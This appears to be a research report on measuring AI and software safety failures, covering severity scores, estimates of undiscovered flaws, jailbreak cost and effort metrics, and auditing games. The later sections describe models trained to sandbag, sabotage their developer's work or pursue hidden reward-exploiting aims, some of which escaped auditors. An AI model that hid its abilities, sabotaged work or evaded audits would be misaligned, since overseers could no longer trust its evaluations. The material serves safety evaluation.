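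VulnCheck also puts vulnerable computers online as decoys to see who attacks them. In the first half of 2026 the decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 newly listed flaws, and only 12 of the 61 were on CISA's list. Attackers used two of the flaws in LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, to get into systems and collect passwords and keys. Neither flaw was on CISA's list when Garrity wrote. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in showing that the free government list is incomplete, but that interest would not easily explain a count of 12 out of 61.

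These lists also don't record how much damage attackers did. A flaw gets one entry whether criminals used it against one company or 10,000 hospitals.

### Invented vulnerabilities with high scores

CVSS scores a description of a flaw, so a fictional flaw can score as high as a real one. In July 2026 someone published 55 advisories, many of them about SQLite, a widely used database program. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company JFrog judged 54 of the 55 to be entirely fabricated, probably by a language model. The other described a real bug but included unverified details.

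JFrog gives a full analysis of six advisories, which had severity scores from 7.5 to 9.8. One advisory placed the flaw at lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that is only 2,706 lines long. Another cited a function that did not exist in the version it named. The researchers compiled SQLite and ran the sample attacks from the advisories, and none caused a crash.

The fake CVEs got through because anyone can describe a vulnerability in MITRE's public form and propose a CVSS score. No later step requires anyone to reproduce the bug. NVD used to analyze incoming CVEs by hand, but it cut back in 2024 when it could no longer keep up. Hipp, SQLite's lead developer, writes that MITRE never contacted his team (*Fake CVEs against SQLite*, 2026). MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch within days (Coopersmith, *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, 2026).

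The software company Red Hat rated one of the invented flaws 10.0, the highest possible score, then lowered the rating to 7.6 by the next day. Berger doesn't give Red Hat's reason for either number. NVD gives 10.0 to any vulnerability whose publisher provides no details, but a worst-case rule like that may not explain Red Hat's first score, because the fake advisory contained plenty of detail.

Real SQLite flaws can also look worse than they are. SQLite's developers say that every past vulnerability in the program required an attacker who could run their own database commands or supply a malicious database file, and that few applications allow either. They have an interest in saying so, but a company can check whether its own software allows either. The developers also complain that people who report flaws earn rewards based on the number and severity of their CVEs, which gives these people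 a reason to exaggerate.

### Severity ratings for model failures

Most AI safety tests do not measure severity. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguished levels of harm. Only 14 of those justified their levels, by citing earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. The other 22 relied on their creators' judgment, took labels from a language model or gave no reason.

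CVSS doesn't capture the harm done by dangerous advice. If a chatbot gives someone bomb instructions, no data leaks and no computer stops working, so the impacts on confidentiality, integrity and availability are all 0, and so is the overall score. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System that starts from a CVSS score and adjusts it for features of AI agents, such as how much they can do on their own. This makes sense for a flaw that lets an attacker take over an agent with access to a bank account, but is much less suitable for harmful advice.

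Severity scales made for AI can also misrepresent harm. 0DIN's severity score for a jailbreak combines the harm from one success with the number of models the jailbreak works on. A jailbreak that works only on the most popular chatbot could therefore score lower than one that works on five rarely used models.

Raters may also disagree about the same failure. Martinuz and Ceravolo cite a 2024 study by Wunder and colleagues in which different assessors gave inconsistent CVSS scores, even though CVSS uses fixed questions. Conversations are probably harder to judge. Yu and colleagues built a test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems, and their automated grader gave exactly the same label as an expert on 77% of 30 sampled answers. The labels differed mainly where the expert inferred a meaning that the conversation did not state. They were labels for the quality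 of the answer rather than the severity of harm, and with only 30 answers the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 90%.

### Why severity labels cannot be added or averaged

Labels such as low, medium and high are ordinal, so they give the order of the levels but not the distance between them. Suppose a dashboard codes them as 1, 2 and 3. Model A has two medium failures, and model B has one low and one high, so both average 2. If a low failure harms 1 person, a medium one 10 and a high one 1,000, model A's failures harm 20 people and model B's harm 1,001. If a high failure instead harms 15 people, model B's failures harm only 16, which makes it the safer model. The labels are the same in both cases, so which model is worse can't be determined from the labels alone.

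CVSS scores started as five ranked levels, though their decimal point makes them look more like measurements. A score of 8 does not mean twice as much harm as a score of 4.

A developer can add up severity ratings if it first decides how much worse each level is than the others. For their mental health test, Yu and colleagues took an existing scale from 0 to 3 and asked experts to weight the levels, which gave 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Ten failures at level 1 then count as much as one at level 3, whereas with the original numbers they would have counted more than three times as much. The weights are still opinions, but readers can see and dispute them. Highflame's formula also has explicit weights, and anyone who relies on its total accepts that one critical finding is exactly as bad as two high ones.

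Harms are easier to add up when they have a natural unit, such as money. Yu and colleagues estimated what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized chatbot service with 3.6 million queries a year. They assumed that 1% of queries are relevant attacks, 0.6% of those succeed, 0.2% of the successes lead to a legal claim, and a claim costs about $31,600. Multiplying these figures gives roughly $14,000 a year. They offer this only as an order of magnitude, and it measures the company's liability rather than the harm to authors.

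### When fewer "high" findings mean more harm

A severity tally can improve while expected harm rises, because it counts kinds of failure without measuring how often each one happens. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a month and ten known failures that its developer rates as high severity. Nine are obscure jailbreaks, each of which causes harm in one conversation per million. In the tenth, the chatbot tells people with heart attack symptoms to wait until morning, which happens in one conversation per 10,000. An update fixes eight of the jailbreaks but makes the bad medical advice slightly more common.

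| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| "High" findings | 10 | 2 |
| Monthly harms from jailbreaks | 90 | 10 |
| Monthly harms from bad medical advice | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Total monthly harms | 1,090 | 1,210 |

The dashboard shows an 80% improvement, while the number of harms has risen by 11%. Even if the update had not changed the medical advice, harms would have fallen by only 7%. The example assumes that all harms are equally bad. If one jailbreak could help someone kill thousands of people, fixing it might easily be worth 200 more cases of bad advice.

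### Weighting failures by real-world prevalence

Yu and colleagues' formula, which multiplies a failure rate by how common such requests are, would have exposed the problem in that example. They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, using refusal rates from a benchmark and the prevalence of each kind of request in WildChat. As of August 2026, however, two of the four results in their table did not follow from the formula. These are the figures per million queries:

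| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Printed result | Result by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 10 | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 70 | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 11,500 | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 1,200 | 9,010 |

For violence, the formula gives (1 − 0.806) × 0.0079, or about 0.0015, rather than the printed 0.0115. Swapping the prevalences of violence and sexual content reproduces both printed results, so someone probably mixed up the two rows. If the table's prevalences are correct, sexual content is the most common failure, at about six times the rate of violence, whereas the printed results make violence almost ten times as common as sexual content. The paper's general point holds either way, because refusal rates between 81% and 98% hide several-hundredfold differences in how often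 users see each kind of failure.

Sexual content failures come out about 820 times as common as self-harm failures, but if the average self-harm failure is 1,000 times as harmful, self-harm failures still do more harm in total.

Prevalence also depends on how many people use a product. In the mental health test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. But Yu and colleagues estimated that Sol's potential harm was about 14 times as great, mainly because they assumed that ChatGPT reaches about 20 times as many of these teenagers. A parent choosing a chatbot should care about the risk per conversation rather than the total harm, which a health official would want to know.

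### Using ratings to decide what to fix first

The best defense of rough severity ratings is that teams have to decide what to fix first. A team with 20 known failures and time to fix three needs to rank them, and ordinal labels are enough for that. The team doesn't need to know whether a failure rated high is five or fifty times as bad as one rated low. The ratings don't have to be very accurate either, as long as they rank helping with a poisoning as more severe than using bad language.

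There is some evidence that severity ratings track harm in software. CVSS did worse than EPSS in the 2025 comparison, but it identified five of the 40 flaws that were added to CISA's list, compared with about two expected from a random choice. SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, calls CVSS well designed and useful but warns that a dormant flaw rated 9.8 in obscure software is less dangerous than one rated 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using.

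The usual remedy is to combine severity with other information. Garrity describes recent CISA guidance that recommends fixing some flaws within three days, depending on whether there is evidence of attacks, whether attackers can automate them, how much damage they can do and whether the system is open to the internet. An AI developer could similarly prioritize a failure that is severe and that users are already running into. Frequency is especially useful when many failures have the same rating. If a developer rates 15 of its 20 failures high, the team can choose which three to fix by comparing how many users encounter each one.

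## Can undiscovered failures be estimated?

A team can rank only the failures it knows about. How much the others matter depends on how many there are and how often people run into them. Statisticians can estimate both from the record of discoveries. The simplest method is to check whether discoveries are slowing down. Security researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether finding and fixing flaws leaves fewer to be found.

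### Whether fixing flaws uses them up

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) cast doubt on whether undiscovered failures can be estimated. Rescorla used records from ICAT, the US government database that later became the NVD, to count the vulnerabilities reported in four operating systems in each quarter after release. If fixing flaws left fewer to find, the counts should have fallen.

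| System | Vulnerabilities | Change in quarterly reports, per quarter | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | 111 | +0.06 | 0.59 |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | 106 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | 39 | −0.31 | 0.17 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | 51 | −0.63 | 0.17 |

None of these trends was statistically significant. Rescorla concluded that the rate of discovery might be constant, in which case publishing and patching vulnerabilities may not make users any safer.

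The results for FreeBSD and Red Hat are weak evidence for a constant rate of discovery. FreeBSD's best-fitting line falls from about 5 reports a quarter to fewer than 2 in roughly three years, but 39 reports are too few to distinguish this decline from chance. Treating that inconclusive result as evidence of a constant rate would repeat the mistake Altman and Bland found in small medical trials. Windows NT and Solaris are better evidence, with more than 100 reports each over nearly seven years. Rescorla also pointed out that errors in the database tended to make flaws look younger than they were, which should have exaggerated any decline.

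In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter had better data on one system, OpenBSD, whose developers were known for taking security seriously. They traced 140 vulnerabilities through the source code to find out when each had entered it, which let them track only the flaws already present in the May 1998 version. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the 7.5-year study and 28 in the second half. One of the seven statistical models they tried fitted the data acceptably, and they used it to estimate that about 68% of the old flaws had been found by the end. Discovery was slow, though, and half of the old flaws that were found took more than 2.6 years to turn up.

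The drop from 58 to 28 might also mean that fewer people were looking. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they could not measure effort or skill, because vulnerability reports don't record them. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people fixing vulnerabilities in Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A year with few fixes may therefore be one in which staff were busy with other work.

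Estimates of depletion also change as data accumulate. Ozment had analyzed a smaller set of OpenBSD flaws a year earlier in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. The larger set showed that depletion had started later and was slower than he first thought.

### Firefox and curl after searches with AI

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities. They concluded that both programs had become more secure with age and that the number of flaws left in each was falling.

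In early 2026, Mozilla began searching for security bugs in Firefox with Claude, and the number of fixes jumped. Mozilla had fixed between 17 and 31 a month in 2025, according to a chart described by the software developer Simon Willison. It fixed 61 in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April, so April alone exceeded the total for 2025. Some of the bugs had been in the code for 15 or 20 years.

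Shi and colleagues may still have been right that Firefox was improving, since fixing a flaw removes it even if others remain. But a falling or steady discovery rate shows only that the current searchers are running out of flaws they know how to find. The monthly figures for 2025 gave no reason to expect 423 fixes in one month.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that "the defects are finite" and that developers will now be able to find them all. As evidence, it says that the AI had found no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. The defects in any one version of Firefox are surely finite, but a finite number can be very large, and developers keep adding code. Willison notes that Firefox's other defenses blocked many of the AI's attempted attacks, so some of the remaining flaws may be of little use to an attacker.

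In his blog post *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), curl's maintainer, Stenberg, suggested a way to test whether undiscovered vulnerabilities are running out. If tools were finding nearly all of them, only those that developers had just added would remain, so the age of newly reported vulnerabilities should fall toward zero. In April 2026, curl's figures showed no such fall. Age is a better guide than the number of reports because it depends less on how many people are searching.

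Stenberg's graph may change slowly, however, because it shows the average age of all curl vulnerabilities ever reported. The April release brought the total to 188, of which eight were newly reported. Even if all eight had just been introduced into the code, they would have lowered the average by only about 4%. A graph of the age of the vulnerabilities newly reported with each release would show depletion sooner.

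Curl's later counts show no sign of its flaws running out either. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of June 12, 2026 mentions 18 vulnerabilities awaiting the next release, and the October release fixed 22. One of the 22 was only the third since 2021 that the project had rated high severity. But people were also searching much harder, and reports in the spring arrived at about twice the 2025 rate.

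The maintainers have since finished a first review of the 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg writes that they judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. This could be an early sign that the serious flaws are getting scarce, or it could result from the maintainers' recent decision to stop counting many unlikely problems as vulnerabilities.

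### The chance that the next failure is new

Good–Turing estimation doesn't require anyone to know how many flaws exist. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It estimates the undiscovered share, which is the probability that the next failure someone encounters will be of a kind not yet recorded:

undiscovered share ≈ s ÷ n

The chance that the next recorded failure is of a new kind is about s/n, where n is the number of recorded encounters with failures and s is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. If a developer has recorded 200 encounters, and 30 kinds of failure appear once, that chance is about 15%.

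This works because any of the 200 encounters could have come last. An encounter in that position would have been of a new kind only if none of the other 199 was of the same kind, which is true of 30 of the 200.

The 15% is a share of encounters, so it can't be used to work out how many kinds are missing. There might be one fairly common kind that testers were unlucky not to see, or thousands of very rare ones. The estimate is also uncertain. If 10 kinds appeared exactly twice, a 1983 approximation by the statistician Warren Esty gives a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 22%.

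A catalogue that lists each failure once doesn't record how often each one appeared, which this method needs. If the 200 encounters were of 70 kinds, the catalogue would have 70 entries whether 30 of those kinds had appeared only once, giving an estimated undiscovered share of 15%, or only 5 had, giving 2.5%. Someone who applied the formula to the catalogue itself would count all 70 kinds as having appeared once and conclude that the next failure was certain to be new.

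Many organizations receive the missing information but discard it. 0DIN accepts only original reports, so a jailbreak that 50 people submit counts the same as one that a single person submits. Anthropic counts duplicates in its Glasswing ledger, but calculating the ratio would also require the number of flaws that Claude found exactly once.

### From rainforests to software testing

Ecologists use the same formula to estimate how much of a forest's insect life they have sampled. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each input corresponds to an insect, and the path it takes through the program's code or the error it triggers corresponds to the insect's species.

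Even when a fuzzer has found no vulnerabilities, testers can estimate an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose one. Suppose the fuzzer has run a billion inputs and 10 paths have appeared exactly once. The chance that the next input takes a new path is then about 1 in 100 million. If any input that exposed a vulnerability would also take a new path, the chance that the next input exposes one can't be much higher than that.

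Böhme tested the method by running AFL, a popular fuzzer, on six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly low bias and became more accurate as the fuzzer ran more inputs. This is encouraging because AFL breaks one of the formula's assumptions. It builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, rather than choosing them purely at random. But a human red teamer adapts much more than AFL does and tries far fewer prompts.

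Böhme's estimate is also about what the fuzzer will find if it keeps running. Random inputs may almost never trigger a flaw that users trigger every day or that an attacker triggers on purpose.

### A proposed upper bound on users' risk

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply the ratio to users instead in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*. They argue that if the encounters come from people using a test version, s ÷ n is an upper bound on the probability that a user of the released software will meet a defect that testing missed.

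The ratio is slightly too high on average. Suppose a kind of failure makes up a fraction p of all encounters. The chance that it has not appeared after n encounters is (1 − p)^n, so it adds p(1 − p)^n to the expected undiscovered share. It adds slightly more, p(1 − p)^(n−1), to the expected ratio.

A number that is too high on average can still be too low much of the time. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs:

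| Encounters | Average ratio | Average true share | Samples in which the ratio was too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 47% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 43% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 11% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% |

With 25 encounters, treating the ratio as an upper limit would have been wrong almost half the time. The rule of three gives an upper limit that is too low at most about 5% of the time when its assumptions hold.

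The result for 100 encounters looks better only because all 20 bugs had already appeared in about 89% of those samples, so the ratio could not have been too low. In the other 11%, at least one bug was missing, and the bound failed in nearly all of them. Even one missing bug accounts for 5% of encounters, so the ratio would have been high enough only if at least five bugs had appeared exactly once, which is very unlikely after 100 encounters.

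Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call the estimate "accurate but noisy" and suggest adding a margin for sampling error. A release decision would need that margin, because without it the ratio is 0 whenever every known kind of failure has appeared at least twice, and that does not show that new failures are impossible.

In the example of 200 encounters, 15% is the chance that a given failure is new, not the share of users who will meet a new failure. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a failure, about 15 conversations in 100,000 will contain a new kind of failure. Users will also keep running into any known failures that the developer hasn't fixed.

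The simulations are the only test in the paper. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas did not use real bug archives, because people usually file a bug only once, however many users it affects. They recommend automatic crash reports, which can count every user who hits a bug. A language model that gives dangerous advice doesn't crash, so its developer would need a grader or a user to notice each failure.

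### Comparing what two teams found

Capture–recapture estimates the total number of failures from the overlap between two searches. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then check how many animals in the next catch are marked.

Suppose one red team finds 40 kinds of failure, another finds 30, and 12 kinds are on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it found 30% of all failures, and that came to 30, there must be about 100 in total:

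total ≈ 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The teams have found 58 different kinds between them, so about 42 remain undiscovered. Even if all the method's assumptions hold, this estimate is very uncertain because only 12 kinds were found by both teams. The 95% interval for the total is roughly 65 to 130.

The main assumption is that the failures one team finds are no easier than any others for the second team to find. This is often false for red teams, because they read the same papers and try the same tricks. Suppose a model has 200 kinds of failure, of which 100 appear in English and 100 appear only in languages that neither team speaks. If the teams independently find 40% and 30% of the English failures, we would expect 12 to be found by both, which gives an estimated total of 100. That estimate would be correct for the failures these teams could find, but it would leave out the other 100.

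The estimate can be too high if the teams divide the work. If one concentrates on text and the other on images, they may have only three failures in common, which gives an estimate of 400. Comparing the teams' methods before using the formula would at least show whether the estimate is likely to be too high or too low.

AI is probably making searches more alike. By 2026 almost every security report that curl received involved AI, and Stenberg noticed duplicates so detailed that he thought people writing by hand could not have produced them. etn.se's *New problem* says that maintainers can receive reports of exactly the same flaw several days in a row. Because Claude tends to find the same things, two teams that both use it may overlap heavily, and the formula would then give a low estimate of how many flaws remain. A team using a better model could still find many more, as happened with Firefox.

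Software researchers have also tried capture–recapture with user reports after release. Bucholz and Laplante proposed this in 2009 but, according to Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, conceded that it gives no information about defects so rare that nobody reports them. For a safety dashboard, those defects may include some of the most important failures.

### Forecasting from the most failure-prone prompts

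All these methods require recorded failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* describes a method that can forecast failures before a model has produced any, because it uses the probability of a harmful answer. A prompt that has produced 100 safe answers may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful one, and researchers can often calculate that chance directly from the model.

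Jones and colleagues extrapolate from how the highest of these chances grows with the number of prompts. They assume that, when the highest chance is written as 10^(−k), each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks k by the same proportion.

Suppose the prompt most likely to work among 100 has a one in a million chance (k = 6), and the one most likely to work among 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance (k = 4). The exponent k has shrunk by a third. Among 10,000 prompts, k should shrink by another third to 2.67, a chance of about 1 in 460. Among 100,000, it should be about 1.78, or 1 in 60. A developer that had tested only 1,000 prompts would therefore have warning that some user's prompt would probably be quite likely to work. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest chances in the test set.

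The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. In most experiments, they calculated the chance that a model would give one particular harmful answer, which takes less computation than generating and grading many answers.

In 72% of cases, forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 prompts came within a factor of ten of the highest chance of failure among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error, on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of more than 3,000 on that scale. The method is therefore often useful but sometimes badly wrong, and a developer has no obvious way to tell in advance which forecasts will be wrong.

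The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts instead of just the riskiest. Jones and colleagues consider underestimates more dangerous than overestimates because underestimates give developers false confidence.

In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word from the harmful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any prompt would have more than a 50% chance of success.

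They also tested whether instructions from a business customer, such as telling the model to act as a medical assistant, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer had an average error of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points when no test prompt had yet made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

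These experiments extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, whereas popular models answer billions of prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but they did not test this because generating and checking that many prompts would cost too much. The test prompts and the later ones also came from the same source, so the experiments did not show whether the forecasts hold when users behave differently or attackers learn from failed attempts. No later study appears to have compared such a forecast with what a model did after release. OpenAI's deployment simulation made that kind of comparison, but only for behavior common enough to count directly.

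### Why language models are harder

Attackers can make the undiscovered share misleading by reusing what works. Suppose the developer has recorded 200 encounters, with 30 kinds of failure appearing only once, and then records 800 more, all with one popular jailbreak. The share falls from 15% to 3%. That may be a good forecast for the next encounter, which will probably involve the popular jailbreak again, but the model is no harder to break in new ways. Bug bounties have the opposite effect. They pay people to find new failures, so their reports contain more new kinds than ordinary use would.

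A model update can make the old counts out of date, because retraining changes many behaviors at once. Fixing one failure can also expose another that it was hiding. If an agent often crashes when it opens a customer's files, it will seldom get far enough to delete them, and fixing the crash could make deletions common. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas say their estimate is valid only for the software as it stands. At one failure per 1,000 conversations, a developer would need to grade about 200,000 conversations with each new version to find another 200 failures. A company with many users could do that, but an outside auditor probably could not.

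The old WildChat conversations were a poor guide to how agents behave, probably because the way people use a model changes even when the model doesn't.

The most basic difficulty is deciding when two failures are the same kind. In the running example, a developer could merge the 30 kinds that appear once into five broader kinds with six encounters each, and the undiscovered share would drop from 15% to 0. If the developer treated every difference in wording as a new kind, the share would rise to 100%. Each figure would be correct for the categories used. Since the field has no agreed categories, two developers' estimates are unlikely to be comparable.

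Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show how much the choice of categories matters in a different area of machine learning. They measured the share of a data set that falls into categories with fewer than five examples. For recordings from wearable sensors, they began with 14 categories of physical activity. Dividing these by sensor tilt and movement intensity produced 78 categories and increased the share. Still finer categories raised it to about 95%. They got a similar figure for diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions and took this as a sign that the problem is general, but it may just mean that 275 admissions are too few for so many diagnoses.

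A developer can reduce this problem by choosing its categories before counting failures and reporting estimates for both broad and narrow categories. If the undiscovered share is 4% with broad categories and 20% with narrow ones, the developer would know that most new failures are likely to be variations on familiar ones, which would be useful even if people disagree about which categories are right.

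Nobody appears to have validated Good–Turing estimation or capture–recapture on failures that red teams found in a language model. Böhme's results come from fuzzers, and Jones and colleagues used prompts from a program that did not adapt to the model's answers.

A developer with good records could run the test without much work. The developer would need the date of every failure, including repeats, and someone to sort the failures into kinds without knowing their order. If the first 1,000 failures gave an estimated undiscovered share of 15%, about 15 of the next 100 failures should be of new kinds, or slightly fewer, since each discovery leaves less to find. Repeating the comparison with failures from before and after a model update would show how quickly the estimate goes out of date.

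## Which measurements would tell a reader more?

A replacement for the usual counts and pass rates tells a reader more if it differs between safe and unsafe models, if the publisher can't improve it without making the model safer, and if outsiders can check it. Some measures covered earlier fail at least one of these tests. Type recidivism rises as people search more, outsiders can't check OpenAI's forecasts without access to its private conversations, and the undiscovered share depends on how the publisher sorts failures.

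### Effort to first failure

An attack success rate doesn't show how hard the attacker had to work. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) used an automated attacker to measure this effort for AI agents. The attacker made up to ten attempts at each of 176 requests (44 harmful tasks, each worded four ways), stopping at its first success. Each attempt followed a new plan over a conversation of up to ten turns.

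A discovery curve plots the share of requests on which the attacker has succeeded by the first attempt, the second and so on. Talokar and colleagues summarize the curve by adding up its heights:

restricted mean jailbreak discovery = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(10)

D(s) is the share of requests on which the attacker has succeeded by attempt s. Suppose two models both have an attack success rate of 50% after ten attempts. If every successful attack on the first model works on attempt 1, the sum of D(s) over the ten attempts is 10 × 0.5 = 5. If every successful attack on the second takes until attempt 10, the sum is only 0.5, because the second model is much harder to break. The mean is called "restricted" because it covers only ten attempts, so it doesn't measure what would happen on an eleventh.

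In English, the attacker eventually succeeded on about 29% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, 44% to GPT-5.1 and 85% to Qwen3-Next. The models ranked in the same order at different numbers of attempts, so in this study the curve did not change which model looked safest. The curve would be more useful to a company that suspends accounts after three failed attacks, because that company should care about D(3) rather than D(10).

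The result depends heavily on the attacker. With five attempts per request by Talokar and colleagues' attacker, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored an average of 28 out of 100 for completing harmful tasks. It scored 2.2 against an older attacker designed for chatbots rather than agents. A developer could therefore make its model look more than ten times safer by choosing a weaker attacker.

### Hours and dollars

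The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how much expert time it takes to jailbreak a model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a given area, rose from minutes to several hours, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

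These times vary a lot between companies and kinds of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's red-team leader estimates about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and five hours for others'. Requests that companies have worked less hard to block can take about ten minutes. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. That doesn't show whether safeguards had improved since the earlier report, because the requests may have been different. It is also unclear whether one person or a whole team worked for those six hours.

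A single timing is weak evidence even when the testers are very good. Suppose an attack is equally likely to succeed in every minute of work, and testers break each of two equally strong models once. In about 5% of such comparisons, one break would take at least 40 times as long as the other. Experts probably make steadier progress, so AISI's 40-fold difference is better evidence than this calculation suggests. But AISI could make such figures much more useful by publishing how many independent attempts they come from.

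FAR.AI, which tests other companies' models, measures the effort an attack takes in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and estimated how much an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

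| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all areas tested, or $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

The $14,000 is a lower limit on the average cost per successful attack, much like a rule-of-three bound. If someone spent $42,000 on independent attacks without success, they could be 95% confident that the average cost per success was above $14,000. FAR.AI warns that a skilled attacker would do better than its automated tools, and for some models expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also withheld some attacks, which makes it harder for developers to raise their scores by blocking only the listed ones.

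In an early and very large test of this kind, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added filters and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers* that participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). No participant submitted a report with answers to all ten test questions in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

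The 4,720 hours of testing average about 12 hours per person, so they are not evidence that the filters would withstand one expert working for that long. The prototype also refused far more harmless requests than later versions did, so both effort figures and pass rates should be reported with the refusal rate for harmless requests.

### Planted flaws

Positive controls, which test whether a method catches a model known to be bad, can also show how good human and AI auditors are. In an auditing game, one team trains models with hidden problems and another tries to find them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early game from 2025 in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden aim of exploiting flaws in its reward system.

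In a harder game, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*) gave a team at AISI five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they hid their abilities during tests, and three were harmless but had odd habits intended to confuse the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three harmless models. They judged only one model correctly, and would have judged three correctly by calling every model harmless.

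The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, because its test scores jumped after training on a single correct answer. But retraining sometimes improved harmless models too, and the auditors finished with only two of the five right.

Anthropic had a better result in January 2026 with an easier problem. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, but didn't train them to hide it. A researcher working with an AI auditor correctly distinguished these three from two harmless versions in under two hours. Someone guessing at random would get all five right about 3% of the time.

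Working alone, the AI auditor flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit, and its notes on individual transcripts usually described the sabotage correctly. For the other two saboteurs, however, the summary report left out those notes, and the average scores were no higher than those of the harmless versions. The researcher found the evidence by reading the worst-scoring transcripts, which a dashboard of summaries and average scores would not show.

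Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as secretly favoring Russia's interests or inventing citations. An AI investigator could make ten guesses about each model. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs, and the best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. Averaged across tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3% for models trained with the method that was easiest to investigate to 22.2% for those trained with the hardest.

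All 56 models had a planted behavior, so these results can't show how often the investigator would raise a false alarm. False alarms can be very common. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor examining an ordinary model correctly concluded that it had no planted behavior only about half the time. If an audit found planted flaws 58% of the time and raised false alarms 50% of the time, a clean result would divide the odds that a model is flawed by only about 1.2. This calculation is only illustrative because the two rates come from different experiments, but a reader given a detection rate without a false-alarm rate could easily miss that an audit is this weak.

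### How natural a planted flaw is

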